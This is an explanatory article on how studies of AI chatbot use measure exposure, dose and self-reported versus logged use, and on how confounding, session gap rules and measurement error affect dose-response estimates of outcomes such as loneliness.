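# How Studies Measure Exposure to AI, and What Short Studies Can Say About Long-Run Effects

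## What are exposure, dose and response in a study of AI use?

Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use after late 2022, researchers in psychology, medicine, education and economics have studied how regular contact with them affects people, including their mood, loneliness, beliefs, attachment to the chatbot and ability to do a task unaided. Some studies cover a single conversation, and others follow people for about a year. In every case, researchers need to measure how much contact a person has had with AI. They take most of their vocabulary from toxicology and epidemiology, where scientists have long estimated how much dust a mill worker breathed in or how many cigarettes a patient smoked.

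Exposure is a person's contact with an AI system, described by its amount, timing, content and strength. A dose is the amount of exposure that researchers assign or a person receives, stated in a specific unit, such as twenty minutes, fifty messages or five sessions. The response is the outcome the researchers measure, such as a score on a loneliness questionnaire.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) defines exposure as contact between an agent and the outer boundary of the body, and dose as the amount that gets past that boundary. These terms fit AI use a little awkwardly because a conversation doesn't physically enter the body. The nearest counterpart is a distinction from health promotion, between the dose a programme delivers and the dose participants take in. If researchers ask people to chat with an AI for ten minutes a day, the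 dose delivered is ten minutes, but someone who types one-word replies while watching television receives less. Even health promotion researchers use "dose" loosely. In *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions* (2019), Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe reviewed 130 articles and found the word used for the amount delivered, the amount received, the level of participation and sometimes the quality of delivery.

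Labour economists use "AI exposure" differently, to mean how far AI could do the tasks that make up a job. They typically take a list of an occupation's tasks and rate each against what AI systems can do. The result describes the occupation, whether or not the people in it use AI. A translator who has never used a chatbot still works in a highly exposed job, despite having received a dose of zero. Gardening has low exposure, even for a gardener who gets a large dose by talking to a companion app for two hours every night.

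### Amount, timing and strength

Frequency is how often a person uses AI. Duration is how long the use lasts, which can mean the length of one session or of the whole period over which sessions recur. A session is a stretch of use bounded by some rule, such as a gap of a set number of minutes without a message. Intensity is how strong the studied feature of the AI, such as its warmth, is within a session. Cumulative exposure is total use over a stated period, although EPA reserves that phrase for combined exposure to several agents. Tenure is the time since a person began using AI, regardless of how much they used it.

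For regular use, cumulative exposure is session length times frequency times the length of the period, so very different patterns of use can have the same total. If Ana talks to a chatbot for 60 minutes a day for 10 days and then stops, while Ben talks to the same chatbot for 10 minutes a day for 60 days, each has 600 minutes of exposure.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on a day of use | 60 | 10 |
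| Days of use | 10 | 60 |
| Cumulative exposure over 60 days | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Average per day over 60 days | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tenure at the last session | 10 days | 60 days |
| Time since the last session, on day 60 | 50 days | none |

A questionnaire on average daily use over the past two months would give the same figure for Ana, who used AI for an hour a day for ten days, and Ben, who used it for ten minutes a day for sixty days. But Ana's hour has to replace something, perhaps sleep or an evening with friends, while Ben's ten minutes may fit into spare time. Ben has also had sixty occasions to form a habit, or for his response to weaken as the same stimulus recurs (habituation). If both are tested on day 60, any effect on Ana has had seven weeks to fade. Testing each of them right after their last session removes that problem but compares a ten-day user with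 a sixty-day user.

Epidemiologists often summarise a smoker's history in pack-years, the number of packs a day multiplied by the number of years. Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, called this a serious error, because lung cancer depends far more steeply on years than on packs. In the simple model Peto defends, the excess incidence is proportional to cigarettes per day times the fourth power of years smoked. Half a pack a day for 40 years and two packs a day for 10 years both make 20 pack-years, but the formula gives 40⁴ × 0.5 = 1,280,000 for the first and 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 for the second, a ratio of 64. Nobody has established a comparable law for AI, and for some outcomes heavy use over a short period may well turn out to have the larger effect. Studies of AI use risk a similar error if they combine intensity and duration into one total before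 examining how each affects the outcome.

There is some sign of this in data on AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, and the extra fall was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer. It did not detectably vary with how much time people had been spending on AI each day. However, the study did not randomly assign how long people had held their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in ways unrelated to length of use.

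### The dose-response function

Statisticians make the idea of a response exact by imagining each person at every possible dose. Write Y(d) for the outcome a person would have at dose d. The dose-response function is the average of that outcome if everyone received dose d:

m(d) = E[Y(d)]

where E stands for the average over the population. *Doubly robust dose-response estimation for continuous treatments* (2015) uses the same definition under the name "average potential outcome". The effect of moving from one dose to another is the difference between two points on the curve, and the marginal effect of one more unit is

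m(d + 1) − m(d).

If d is minutes of chatting per day for a month, and average loneliness on a 100-point scale would be 42.0 at 30 minutes and 42.1 at 31, the marginal effect at 30 minutes is 0.1 points. This comparison requires everything else about the exposure, including the system, the topics and the month, to stay fixed. Where daily minutes and number of days both matter, m needs two arguments. Ana's 60 minutes a day for 10 days gives m(60, 10), and Ben's 10 minutes a day for 60 days gives m(10, 60). Both total 600 minutes, but the averages can differ, so "the effect of 600 minutes" has no single value.

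A dose-response curve can take many shapes. If it is linear, each additional unit of dose has the same effect. The clearest AI example is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 British adults each used one of five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The study calls this setting the "dose", but it is intensity in the sense above. After four weeks, participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious rose roughly linearly with the warmth of their version.

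Other outcomes in the same trial followed an inverted U, rising to a peak and then falling. People found the moderately warm version most engaging and grew most attached to it, while the warmest version scored lower on both measures. Kirk and colleagues would have missed the peak if they had tested only the two extremes.

In a saturating curve, each additional unit of dose adds less to the response until the curve goes flat. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as persuaders, weaker models' scores levelled off early in six-turn debates, while stronger models' scores kept rising. A judge model gave those scores, so they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults with a standard depression questionnaire. Compared with non-users, daily users scored 1.08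 points higher and people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. These results are weak evidence of levelling off, because the margins of error overlap widely and the respondents chose their own doses.

A threshold curve stays flat up to some dose and changes only above it. There is little evidence of a threshold in AI use. Perlis and colleagues cite a report by Phang and colleagues on more than three million conversations. In that report, a subset of people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and social withdrawal, while briefer use was associated with better well-being. A threshold would produce that pattern, but so would a small group of people who were already struggling and turned to the chatbot for hours at a time.

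Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, because loneliness and depression scales have different ranges. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. If a loneliness scale has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations is one point. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week abstainers' scores fell by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. A fall of that size would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 46th percentile. The same change in points looks bigger when participants have similar scores, because the standard deviation is smaller.

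### Why light and heavy users do not trace the curve

Each person receives one dose and shows one outcome, so nobody ever observes m(d) directly. The tempting shortcut is to sort people by how much they use AI and plot the average outcome for each group. Let D be the dose a person actually takes, and read the vertical bar below as "among people for whom". The gap between heavy users (60 minutes a day) and light users (10 minutes) then splits into two parts:

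E[Y | D = 60] − E[Y | D = 10]
= ( E[Y(60) | D = 60] − E[Y(10) | D = 60] )
+ ( E[Y(10) | D = 60] − E[Y(10) | D = 10] )

The first bracket is the effect of the additional 50 minutes on the heavy users. The second is the difference that would remain if heavy users cut down to 10 minutes, which AI did not cause. Suppose heavy users average 50 on a loneliness scale and light users average 40, and the heavy users would have averaged 48 at 10 minutes. Then only 2 of the 10 points are an effect of use. A survey can measure the averages of 50 and 40, but not the hypothetical 48. The 2-point effect is also not the same as m(60) − m(10), which averages over everyone, including people who would never choose to use AI for an hour a day.

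The leftover difference has two common sources. One is confounding, in which a third factor affects both exposure and outcome. Someone who loses a job, for example, has more time to chat and more reason to be unhappy. The other is reverse causation, in which the outcome affects the exposure. Both are possible in studies of chatbots. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports a survey in which people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental-health support, after adjustment for other characteristics. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected later used social chatbots more. More chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation later, so each may affect the other, though Folk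 and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

Randomisation deals with both problems by taking the choice of dose away from the participant. If a lottery decides who gets 10 minutes and who gets 60, the groups will be alike on average in loneliness, employment and everything else, including things no one measured. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, call such groups exchangeable, meaning that either group would have had the other's results if given the other's dose. The average outcome at each assigned dose then estimates m(d), provided people take the dose they were assigned. If many people assigned 60 minutes stop after 20, regrouping participants by the minutes they actually used makes the dose partly their choice again.

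When researchers don't assign doses at random, they have to rely on assumptions. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* (2020) sets out the two usual ones. First, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the dose must be unrelated to how they would have fared at any dose. Second, people with any given set of recorded characteristics must have some chance of receiving every dose. The first assumption is hard to believe for chatbot use, because an unrecorded event such as a quarrel or a bad week at work can affect both how much people use a chatbot and how they fare.

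### A gradient as a sign of causation

Epidemiologists could not assign people to smoke for decades, so they had to judge cause from observation. The best-known guide to doing so is *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), a lecture by the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill. It lists nine features of an association to consider before calling it causal, and the fifth is a "biological gradient, or dose-response curve". Hill's example was the yearly death rate from lung cancer among British doctors, which was 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers, 0.57 in those smoking 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more.

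A stepwise rise like that is persuasive because any other cause would have to be more common among smokers than non-smokers, and more common still at each higher level of smoking. Hill thought the case would have been weaker, though not necessarily lost, if light smokers had died at a higher rate than heavy smokers. He also said that none of the nine features could settle the matter and that none was essential.

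Later writers trust the dose-response gradient less, because a confounder can produce one too. Shimonovich and colleagues give the example of alcohol and tuberculosis. If overcrowded housing both leads people to drink more and spreads the disease, tuberculosis will rise with drinking even if alcohol has no effect on it.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose that chatting has no effect on loneliness, so that m(d) is flat, and that each hour a person spends alone in the evening adds 10 minutes of chatting and 2 points of loneliness. People who spend one, two and three evening hours alone will chat for 10, 20 and 30 minutes and score 2, 4 and 6 points higher on loneliness than people who spend none. Loneliness will then rise in a straight line with minutes of use, by 0.2 points per minute, entirely because of the time spent alone.

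An exposure can cause an effect even if the effect doesn't rise steadily with dose. Allergens may have no effect below a threshold. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* gives the example of inhaled steroids for asthma, which presumably work although studies have found no dose-response relationship with lung function. The inverted U that Kirk and colleagues found would also fail a test that required a steady rise, even though participants were randomly assigned their chatbots.

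## What do studies count when they measure AI use?

The example of Ana and Ben assumed a total of 600 minutes. In a real study, researchers have to get the total from their instructions to participants, a questionnaire or chat log timestamps. Each source yields different units, and the same person can look like a heavy user in one unit and a light user in another.

### The common units

An experimenter can set the amount of AI use by telling people how long to chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, or at least 140 minutes in total. The 981 people who completed the trial averaged 5.32 minutes a day, close to the instruction, but individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. The assigned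 time is therefore a poor estimate of how much the heaviest users chatted.

Session length usually means the time from the start to the end of one stretch of use. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed the chat histories of 36 undergraduates, whose sessions lasted 13.2 minutes on average. But the "weekly session length" in their statistical model is the number of interactions a student had in a week.

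Chat services store messages one by one, but researchers still have to decide what counts as one. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt and its reply as a single "turn", so 100 turns in its data would be 200 messages in a study that counts replies separately. Message counts also ignore length, so a one-word "thanks" counts as much as a pasted ten-page contract.

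The choice between these units can change how large a difference in use appears. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot, to a warm or a neutral persona for 18 days. The warm persona raised sessions by 8.1%, total minutes by 10.6% and exchanges by 24.2%, so the difference is three times as large in exchanges as in sessions.

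An active day is any day on which someone used AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) asked 647 people on how many days in the past two weeks they had used a chatbot. For writing messages to other people, the average was 2.25 days and the median was zero, because more than half had not used one for that purpose in that time. A day with one question and a day with five hours of use both count as one active day. Even so, active days are more informative than the calendar span of someone's chat history. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a collection of conversations with companion chatbots, histories span 36 to 120 days, and people were active on 9 to 111 of those days. Each history ends at the person's last message, because a companion may keep sending messages after the person stops replying.

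Frequency scales ask people to choose from a list such as "weekly" or "several times a day". In a follow-up survey for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 63.4% of 500 respondents said they used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32.2% at least daily. The study also asked whether, apart from ChatGPT, people "use any of these other AI chatbots more than once a month". Such questions take seconds to answer, but they don't record how long each use lasts. The top category also has no upper limit, so "several times a day" covers both someone who looks up three recipes and someone who talks to a companion chatbot from morning to night. A researcher who codes monthly, weekly and daily use as 1, 2 and 3 and fits a straight line treats the steps as equal, even though going from monthly to weekly multiplies the number of occasions by about four and going from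 weekly to daily multiplies it by seven.

Studies usually take tenure from a survey question or from the first date in a log, and it includes any months in which the person didn't use the service. Ammari and colleagues define it as the number of weeks between a student's first and last donated message. Because each history stops when the student donates it, someone who started using ChatGPT three weeks before donating has a tenure of at most three weeks, even if they go on to use it for years. Tenure with one service can also miss earlier use of another. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* collected no histories from services other than ChatGPT.

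The students in Ammari and colleagues' study averaged 45 sessions of 13.2 minutes each, or about ten hours in total, in a dataset covering a little over a year. Like pack-years, this total doesn't show the pattern of use, and it is only as accurate as the session lengths used to calculate it.

### From timestamps to minutes

A chat service records when each message arrives, but not when the person starts reading the reply or leaves the room. Researchers therefore use a gap rule to divide messages into sessions. If more than a set time passes between two messages, they count the second as the start of a new session. Each session runs from its first message to its last.

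Suppose Maya sends nine messages in one conversation, the last two of them the next morning.

| Time of message | Minutes since the previous message | Session under a 30-minute rule | Session under a 60-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 20:00 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 20:02 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20:05 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20:25 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 20:27 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21:15 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| 21:18 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuesday 08:00 | 642 | 3 | 2 |
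| 08:03 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total use** | | **27 + 3 + 3 = 33 minutes** | **78 + 3 = 81 minutes** |

The total more than doubles, although Maya did the same thing. The longer rule counts the 48-minute gap as use, though she may have spent it eating dinner. Both rules count the 20-minute gap. A session with only one message would last zero minutes under either rule, however long Maya spent on the answer. Without a gap rule, the conversation would run from Monday evening to Tuesday morning and last just over 12 hours.

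Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories that 300 people had requested under European data-protection law. The average conversation had six turns and lasted 16.6 hours, with a standard deviation of 198.7 hours. These durations very probably run from the first message to the last, including the nights or months before someone reopened an old conversation. If people had been chatting the whole time, their average of 461 conversations would come to about 7,650 hours each, or nearly 11 hours a day over the average history of 714 days. A few conversations reopened after a very long time would also explain why the standard deviation is twelve times the mean.

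Karnam and colleagues take the long durations as one sign of "more continuous and in-depth interactions" than in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose heavy users averaged 0.4 hours per conversation. The number of turns is better evidence for this, with 6.0 per conversation in their data compared with 2.6 in WildChat.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, counted a new session whenever more than an hour passed between two loads of the same conversation. They used the browsing records of US households, which show the pages a computer requested but not what anyone typed. The median gap was 13 seconds when a household loaded the same conversation twice in a row, and about 82 minutes when it loaded a different conversation in between. The one-hour cutoff falls between these medians. It divided 263,008 conversations into 409,133 sessions.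 A 30-minute cutoff would have given 4.9% more sessions, and a two-hour cutoff 4.4% fewer.

Those are small changes, but the number of minutes can change more than the number of sessions, because each gap wrongly counted as use adds its whole length to the total. *Starting Seatwork Earlier as a Valid Measure of Student Engagement* (2025) tried several gap rules on logs from classroom software and settled on 7.5 minutes. The number of sessions barely changed between rules, but gaps of ten minutes or more made the unusually long sessions even longer.

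A crude rule does less harm in a randomised experiment because it is likely to distort both groups in much the same way. Li and colleagues used a 30-minute gap, and their main results held with gaps of 60 and 90 minutes. Comparing totals across studies is riskier. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) examines three earlier studies of phone use that separated brief sessions from sustained ones. Their methods gave different cut-offs when applied to the same data, and two of the three studies didn't explain precisely how they had calculated theirs. If one study finds more brief use than another, readers can't know whether the people or the calculations differed.

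Idle time within a session is harder to deal with. Four minutes spent reading a long answer look the same in a chat log as four minutes spent making tea. Recording the screen helps only a little. *Activity Frames* (2026) describes software that captures the screen repeatedly and counts each capture as at most 90 seconds of activity. This cap limits the error when recording stalls, but it can't show whether the person was paying attention.

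AI agents, which carry out several steps on a person's behalf, complicate the count. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) treats a session as over after ten minutes without a search, rather than the 30 minutes conventional for people, because agents search in faster bursts. An agent may also work for an hour on a single instruction while its user does something else. The log then records an hour of activity, though the user may have been exposed to the AI for only a minute.

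### Comparing speech with typing

In the OpenAI-MIT trial, some participants typed to ChatGPT and others spoke to it. For speech, the researchers could add up the lengths of the audio clips, but typed conversations have no audio. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula they used for both. If the next message comes within a minute, the time between the two messages counts as use. Otherwise, the message counts as 15 seconds of use.

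This formula counts a 50-second pause before the next message as 50 seconds, but a 70-second pause as 15. Maya's nine messages are all more than a minute apart, so they would count as 9 × 15 seconds, or two and a quarter minutes, compared with 33 or 81 minutes under the gap rules. The chatbot's replies would add a little more. When Phang and colleagues checked the formula against the audio clips, its estimates broadly tracked the true length of conversations but tended to be too low.

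They preferred this to counting messages because people type and talk differently. Someone typing may put five questions into one message and get all the answers in one reply, while someone speaking is more likely to ask them one at a time. A message count would make the speaker look like a much heavier user even if both had the same conversation.

The formula may still underestimate time spent on text relative to speech. It captures the time between messages but misses much of the time people spend writing a long one, which Phang and colleagues say can lower the estimate for text. Fang and colleagues report averages of 4.35 minutes a day for text and 6.16 minutes for a voice designed to be lively and expressive, and some of that difference may come from the formula.

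### How much AI use the main trials involve

A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once, however much or little they use AI between measurements. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) call *Tailored to you* a longitudinal study. It had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The table compares that amount of use with the amounts in three other trials. Li and colleagues let people chat as much as they liked, so their row shows how much participants chose to chat, while the other rows show how much they were assigned.

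| Trial | Sessions | Minutes per session | Total minutes | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 | at least 5 | at least 140 | 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 | 5–10 | 100–200 | 4 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 | 15–20 | 75–100 | 0.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.7 on average | 6.9 on average | about 12 | 2.6 |

The total for Fang and colleagues is the published figure. The other totals are the number of sessions multiplied by the minutes per session. Using the average time people actually spent (5.32 minutes a day) would raise the total in the first row to about 149 minutes.

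The highest total in the table is 200 minutes. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) recruited people who said they used chatbots for at least an hour a day. At that rate, a person would reach 200 minutes by the fourth day. A month-long trial can therefore involve less AI use than a heavy user gets in a week.

Two other designs don't fit the table. Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 people talk to the chatbot once and return a month later, which is a long wait after a tiny dose. Zhao and colleagues' trial took AI away, so its dose is measured in days without AI.

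The table also leaves out any AI that participants used on their own. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 47.2% of participants were already using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week before the study. If they continued to do so on their own accounts, the study's five minutes a day were only part of their total use.

### Why equal minutes may not be equal exposure

Total minutes of use don't capture changes in the AI itself, and companies replace their models every few months. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score each from 1 to 10 on how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. By this measure, an hour with a typical 2025 model was a more intense exposure than an hour with a typical 2023 model.

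Karnam and colleagues used donated histories of everyday conversations to measure how often people accepted a suggestion from ChatGPT about what to do next, such as an offer to draft an email. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and the behaviour became more prominent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The new model may not account for all of the rise, because people also brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over the same period. Either way, someone who began using ChatGPT in 2022 differs from someone who began in 2025 in which models they have used as well as in how long they have used it.

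Researchers can avoid this problem by running their own copy of a model. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, whose parameters are public, so no company could update it halfway through the trial. But it was far smaller than the leading systems of the time, and people may react differently to those systems.

A chatbot's memory can change what participants are exposed to even when the model stays the same. In one arm of Akbulut and colleagues' trial, researchers gave the chatbot a summary of all the participant's earlier sessions and updated it after each day, so by the fifth session the chatbot could draw on four days of personal disclosures. In another arm, it kept no memory of earlier sessions. Most of the changes over the five days came from repeated exposure rather than personalisation, although people with a personalised chatbot differed in how they sought advice and shared information.

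In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the chatbot had memory. Participants noticed the difference, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory did not change how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, but it raised their impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points. Memory therefore seems to matter less than one might expect at these doses. Neither trial shows what happens when a chatbot can draw on hundreds of earlier conversations, as it might for the people in Karnam and colleagues' sample.

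In the OpenAI-MIT trial, the chatbot's memory feature was available in every condition, so the researchers can't separate the effect of a fourth week of use from the effect of anything the chatbot stored about the user in the first three. Phang and colleagues suggest that a future study could either require participants to personalise the chatbot or forbid them from doing so.

A chatbot's behaviour can also shift within a single conversation, because the model bases each reply on the messages before it. Akbulut and colleagues read conversations from a two-day pilot with 119 people, found instances of the model escalating the emotional content, and changed its instructions before the main trial. They don't report how often the model did this. A conversation can also grow too long for the model to take all of it into account. Agnes AI keeps everything a user writes in one continuous thread,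 but its model can process at most 40,960 tokens, or fragments of words, at a time.

The chatbot's replies also depend on the user and the medium. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the text chatbot disclosed about as much about itself as participants disclosed to it, which suggests that it was mirroring them. If so, a confiding user and a guarded one had different exposures in the same five minutes of use. An automated classifier rated 47% of the chatbot's text messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of its messages when it spoke in a formal, neutral voice.

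Such differences can also build up over weeks. Phang and colleagues tracked emotional cues, such as pet names and requests for support, in heavy users' conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the cues generally held steady or became less common, but they increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in the users' lives were responsible.

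## How accurate are self-reports and usage logs?

Researchers can measure how much people use AI by asking them or by checking usage logs. Most earlier researchers who studied social media and smartphones asked. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) pooled studies that had collected both measures. The average correlation between them was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which cover things like losing control, had a weaker correlation with the logs, at 0.25. Someone who reports heavy use therefore probably does use digital media more than someone who reports light use, but the amount they report is a poor estimate of their actual use.

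### Comparing people's answers with logs of AI use

Fewer such checks exist for AI. McKinley, Markowitz and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public, covering more than 14 million website visits. AI sites accounted for 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's (Dolan, 2025, *Most people rarely use AI*). The researchers compared self-reports with browsing data only in the public sample, where the correlation was moderate.

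Bad memory is only one possible reason for the mismatch. The histories came from the Chrome browser and left out mobile apps, so someone who mostly uses ChatGPT on a phone could truthfully report heavy use and have almost none in the data. The share of website visits can also understate the share of time spent, because an hour-long conversation may need only one page load.

*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' self-reports with a better log. The researchers first confirmed that the files TikTok gives its users include every video watched. For about 60% of users, the logged time fell within the range they had reported, even with a tolerance of 25% either way. Almost all the others had overestimated their time. Users were more accurate about how often they used TikTok, and 74% gave an answer that matched the log.

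*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with exported ChatGPT histories. Its main comparison used 24 survey responses and 24 histories. Typical daily activity and minutes per session were similar in the two groups, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs showed. The two groups differed much more in what people typed. The share reporting paragraph-length prompts in the survey was about 54 percentage points higher than the share found in the logs, where one-line prompts were far more common. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey.

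These results suggest that people remember roughly how much they use ChatGPT but forget the quick questions. However, Voncken did not link each person's answers to their own log. If half the respondents had reported twice their true use and the rest had reported half of it, the two groups could still have looked similar. With only 24 in each group, similar medians are also weak evidence of accuracy.

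Self-reports and usage logs also disagree about what people use AI for at work. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes a working paper by Bick and colleagues that compared the tasks workers report using AI for with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. Some correlations were as low as 0.10. The logs showed no use for "direct organisational operations", a category that covers 43% of workers. This may be because whoever sorts the logs would count a manager's request for help with a staffing email as writing. These correlations concern kinds of task, so they don't show how accurately people report their minutes of use.

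The wording of a frequency scale can make answers hard to compare. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) analysed 98 interviews at a software company where staff rated their AI use from 0 to 5. On most forms, 5 meant "Most working days", but one team's form gave it a different label that probably meant several times a day. On that team, 31 of 33 people scored 4 or 5, compared with 36 of 65 elsewhere. The team may have used AI more, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. On every form, 0 meant "Rarely", so the scale had no separate answer for people who never used AI.

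People may also leave out use that was rare or that they would rather not admit. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* examined whether workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, had ever used AI to help with a study. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The researchers also tried a method that hides individual answers, in which people say how many statements on a list are true without saying which. Only some people's lists included the statement about AI, and the difference in average counts between the two groups gave an estimate of 14.2%. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that embarrassment wasn't the main problem.

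Yet 68.4% of 408 weekly ChatGPT users had used it on a study at least once, according to their chat histories. About 63% of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If they had behaved like the 408, about 43% of the whole survey sample should have said yes (0.63 × 0.684). Some of the gap may come from forgetting, because AI help appeared in only 1% of submissions. Some may come from differences between the samples, because the people who donated their chat histories were established ChatGPT users who had already completed more than ten studies. Classifier errors could also have contributed, because the classifier judged about 31 submissions per person and a single false positive was enough to label someone as having used AI.

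### What random error does to a slope

Suppose that each extra minute of daily AI use changes loneliness by β points, and that there is no confounding. Let D be a person's true daily minutes, as before, and X the minutes they report. The simplest case is classical error, in which

X = D + e

and the error e averages zero and is unrelated to both the person's true use and their loneliness. A researcher who fits a straight line to loneliness and reported minutes will get, on average,

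slope = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = β × Var(D) / [Var(D) + Var(e)].

Here Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If r is the correlation between reported and true use, then

r² = Cov(X, D)² / [Var(X) × Var(D)] = Var(D) / Var(X),

which is the same fraction. So the slope is β × r². With r = 0.4, it shrinks to 16% of its true value.

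People who report a lot of use include both heavy users and people who guessed too high. If reported and true use correlate at r = 0.4, two groups whose reports differ by 50 minutes differ by only about 8 minutes in true use. If each minute adds 0.1 points of loneliness, a true difference of 50 minutes would add 5 points, but these two groups would differ by only 0.8 points.

The correlation between use and loneliness shrinks less, by a factor of r instead of r². A true correlation of 0.20 would still fall to 0.08, which is much harder to detect. A study needs about 194 people to have an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,224 people to have the same chance of finding one of 0.08.

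Logs contain errors too, so putting Parry and colleagues' figure of 0.38 straight into this formula would understate the accuracy of self-reports. If the errors in surveys and logs are unrelated, the correlation between the two measures is the product of their correlations with true use. If a log correlates 0.8 with true use, for example, the self-reports correlate 0.38 / 0.8 = 0.475 with true use. The slope would then shrink to 23% of its true value, compared with 14% if the log were perfect.

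Random error also distorts the shape of a dose-response curve. Suppose AI use increases loneliness only above 60 minutes a day. Some people who report 40 minutes actually use AI for 70, so average loneliness will start to rise among people who report less than 60, and the sharp threshold will look like a gentle slope. Such errors would also blur the difference between daily users and those who used AI several times a day in Perlis and colleagues' study, which is one more reason to be cautious about the apparent levelling off.

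### Errors that depend on mood or amount of use

Classical error pulls a slope towards zero, but errors related to mood or to how much people use AI may not. Researchers therefore can't always assume, as they sometimes do, that the true effect is larger than the one they found. In the TikTok result, nearly all the large errors ran in the same direction, which already violates one part of the classical assumption.

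Errors in self-reported use can create a relationship between use and loneliness where none exists. For example, imagine a survey in which everyone actually chats for 30 minutes a day, and half score 45 on a loneliness scale while the other half score 40. If the lonelier half remember chatting for 40 minutes and the others remember 20, the survey will show loneliness rising by 0.25 points per minute. If the lonelier half are embarrassed and say 20 minutes while the others say 40, it will show loneliness falling by 0.25 points per minute. A larger sample would make either estimate look more certain without correcting the error.

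Errors that depend on the amount of use can make a real effect look larger or smaller than it is. In the next table, light users actually chat for 10 minutes a day and score 40, while heavy users actually chat for 60 minutes and score 45.

| How people report their use | Light users report | Heavy users report | Points of loneliness per reported minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.10 |
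| Light users guess too high, heavy users too low | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 0.20 |
| Heavy users guess much too high | 10 minutes | 110 minutes | 0.05 |

Within each row, people's reports correlate perfectly with their true use, so they rank light and heavy users correctly. But a high correlation with logs doesn't guarantee that the estimated effect per minute is right. If everybody reported exactly twice their true use, r would be 1 and the estimated effect per minute would be half the true one.

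Random assignment avoids these problems as long as researchers compare people by their assigned dose instead of the use they report.

### What logs leave out

A log doesn't depend on memory, but it usually covers one account with one service. Among the 408 Prolific workers who gave researchers their ChatGPT histories, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month. If someone switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, their ChatGPT log would seem to show them using AI less, even if their total use stayed the same.

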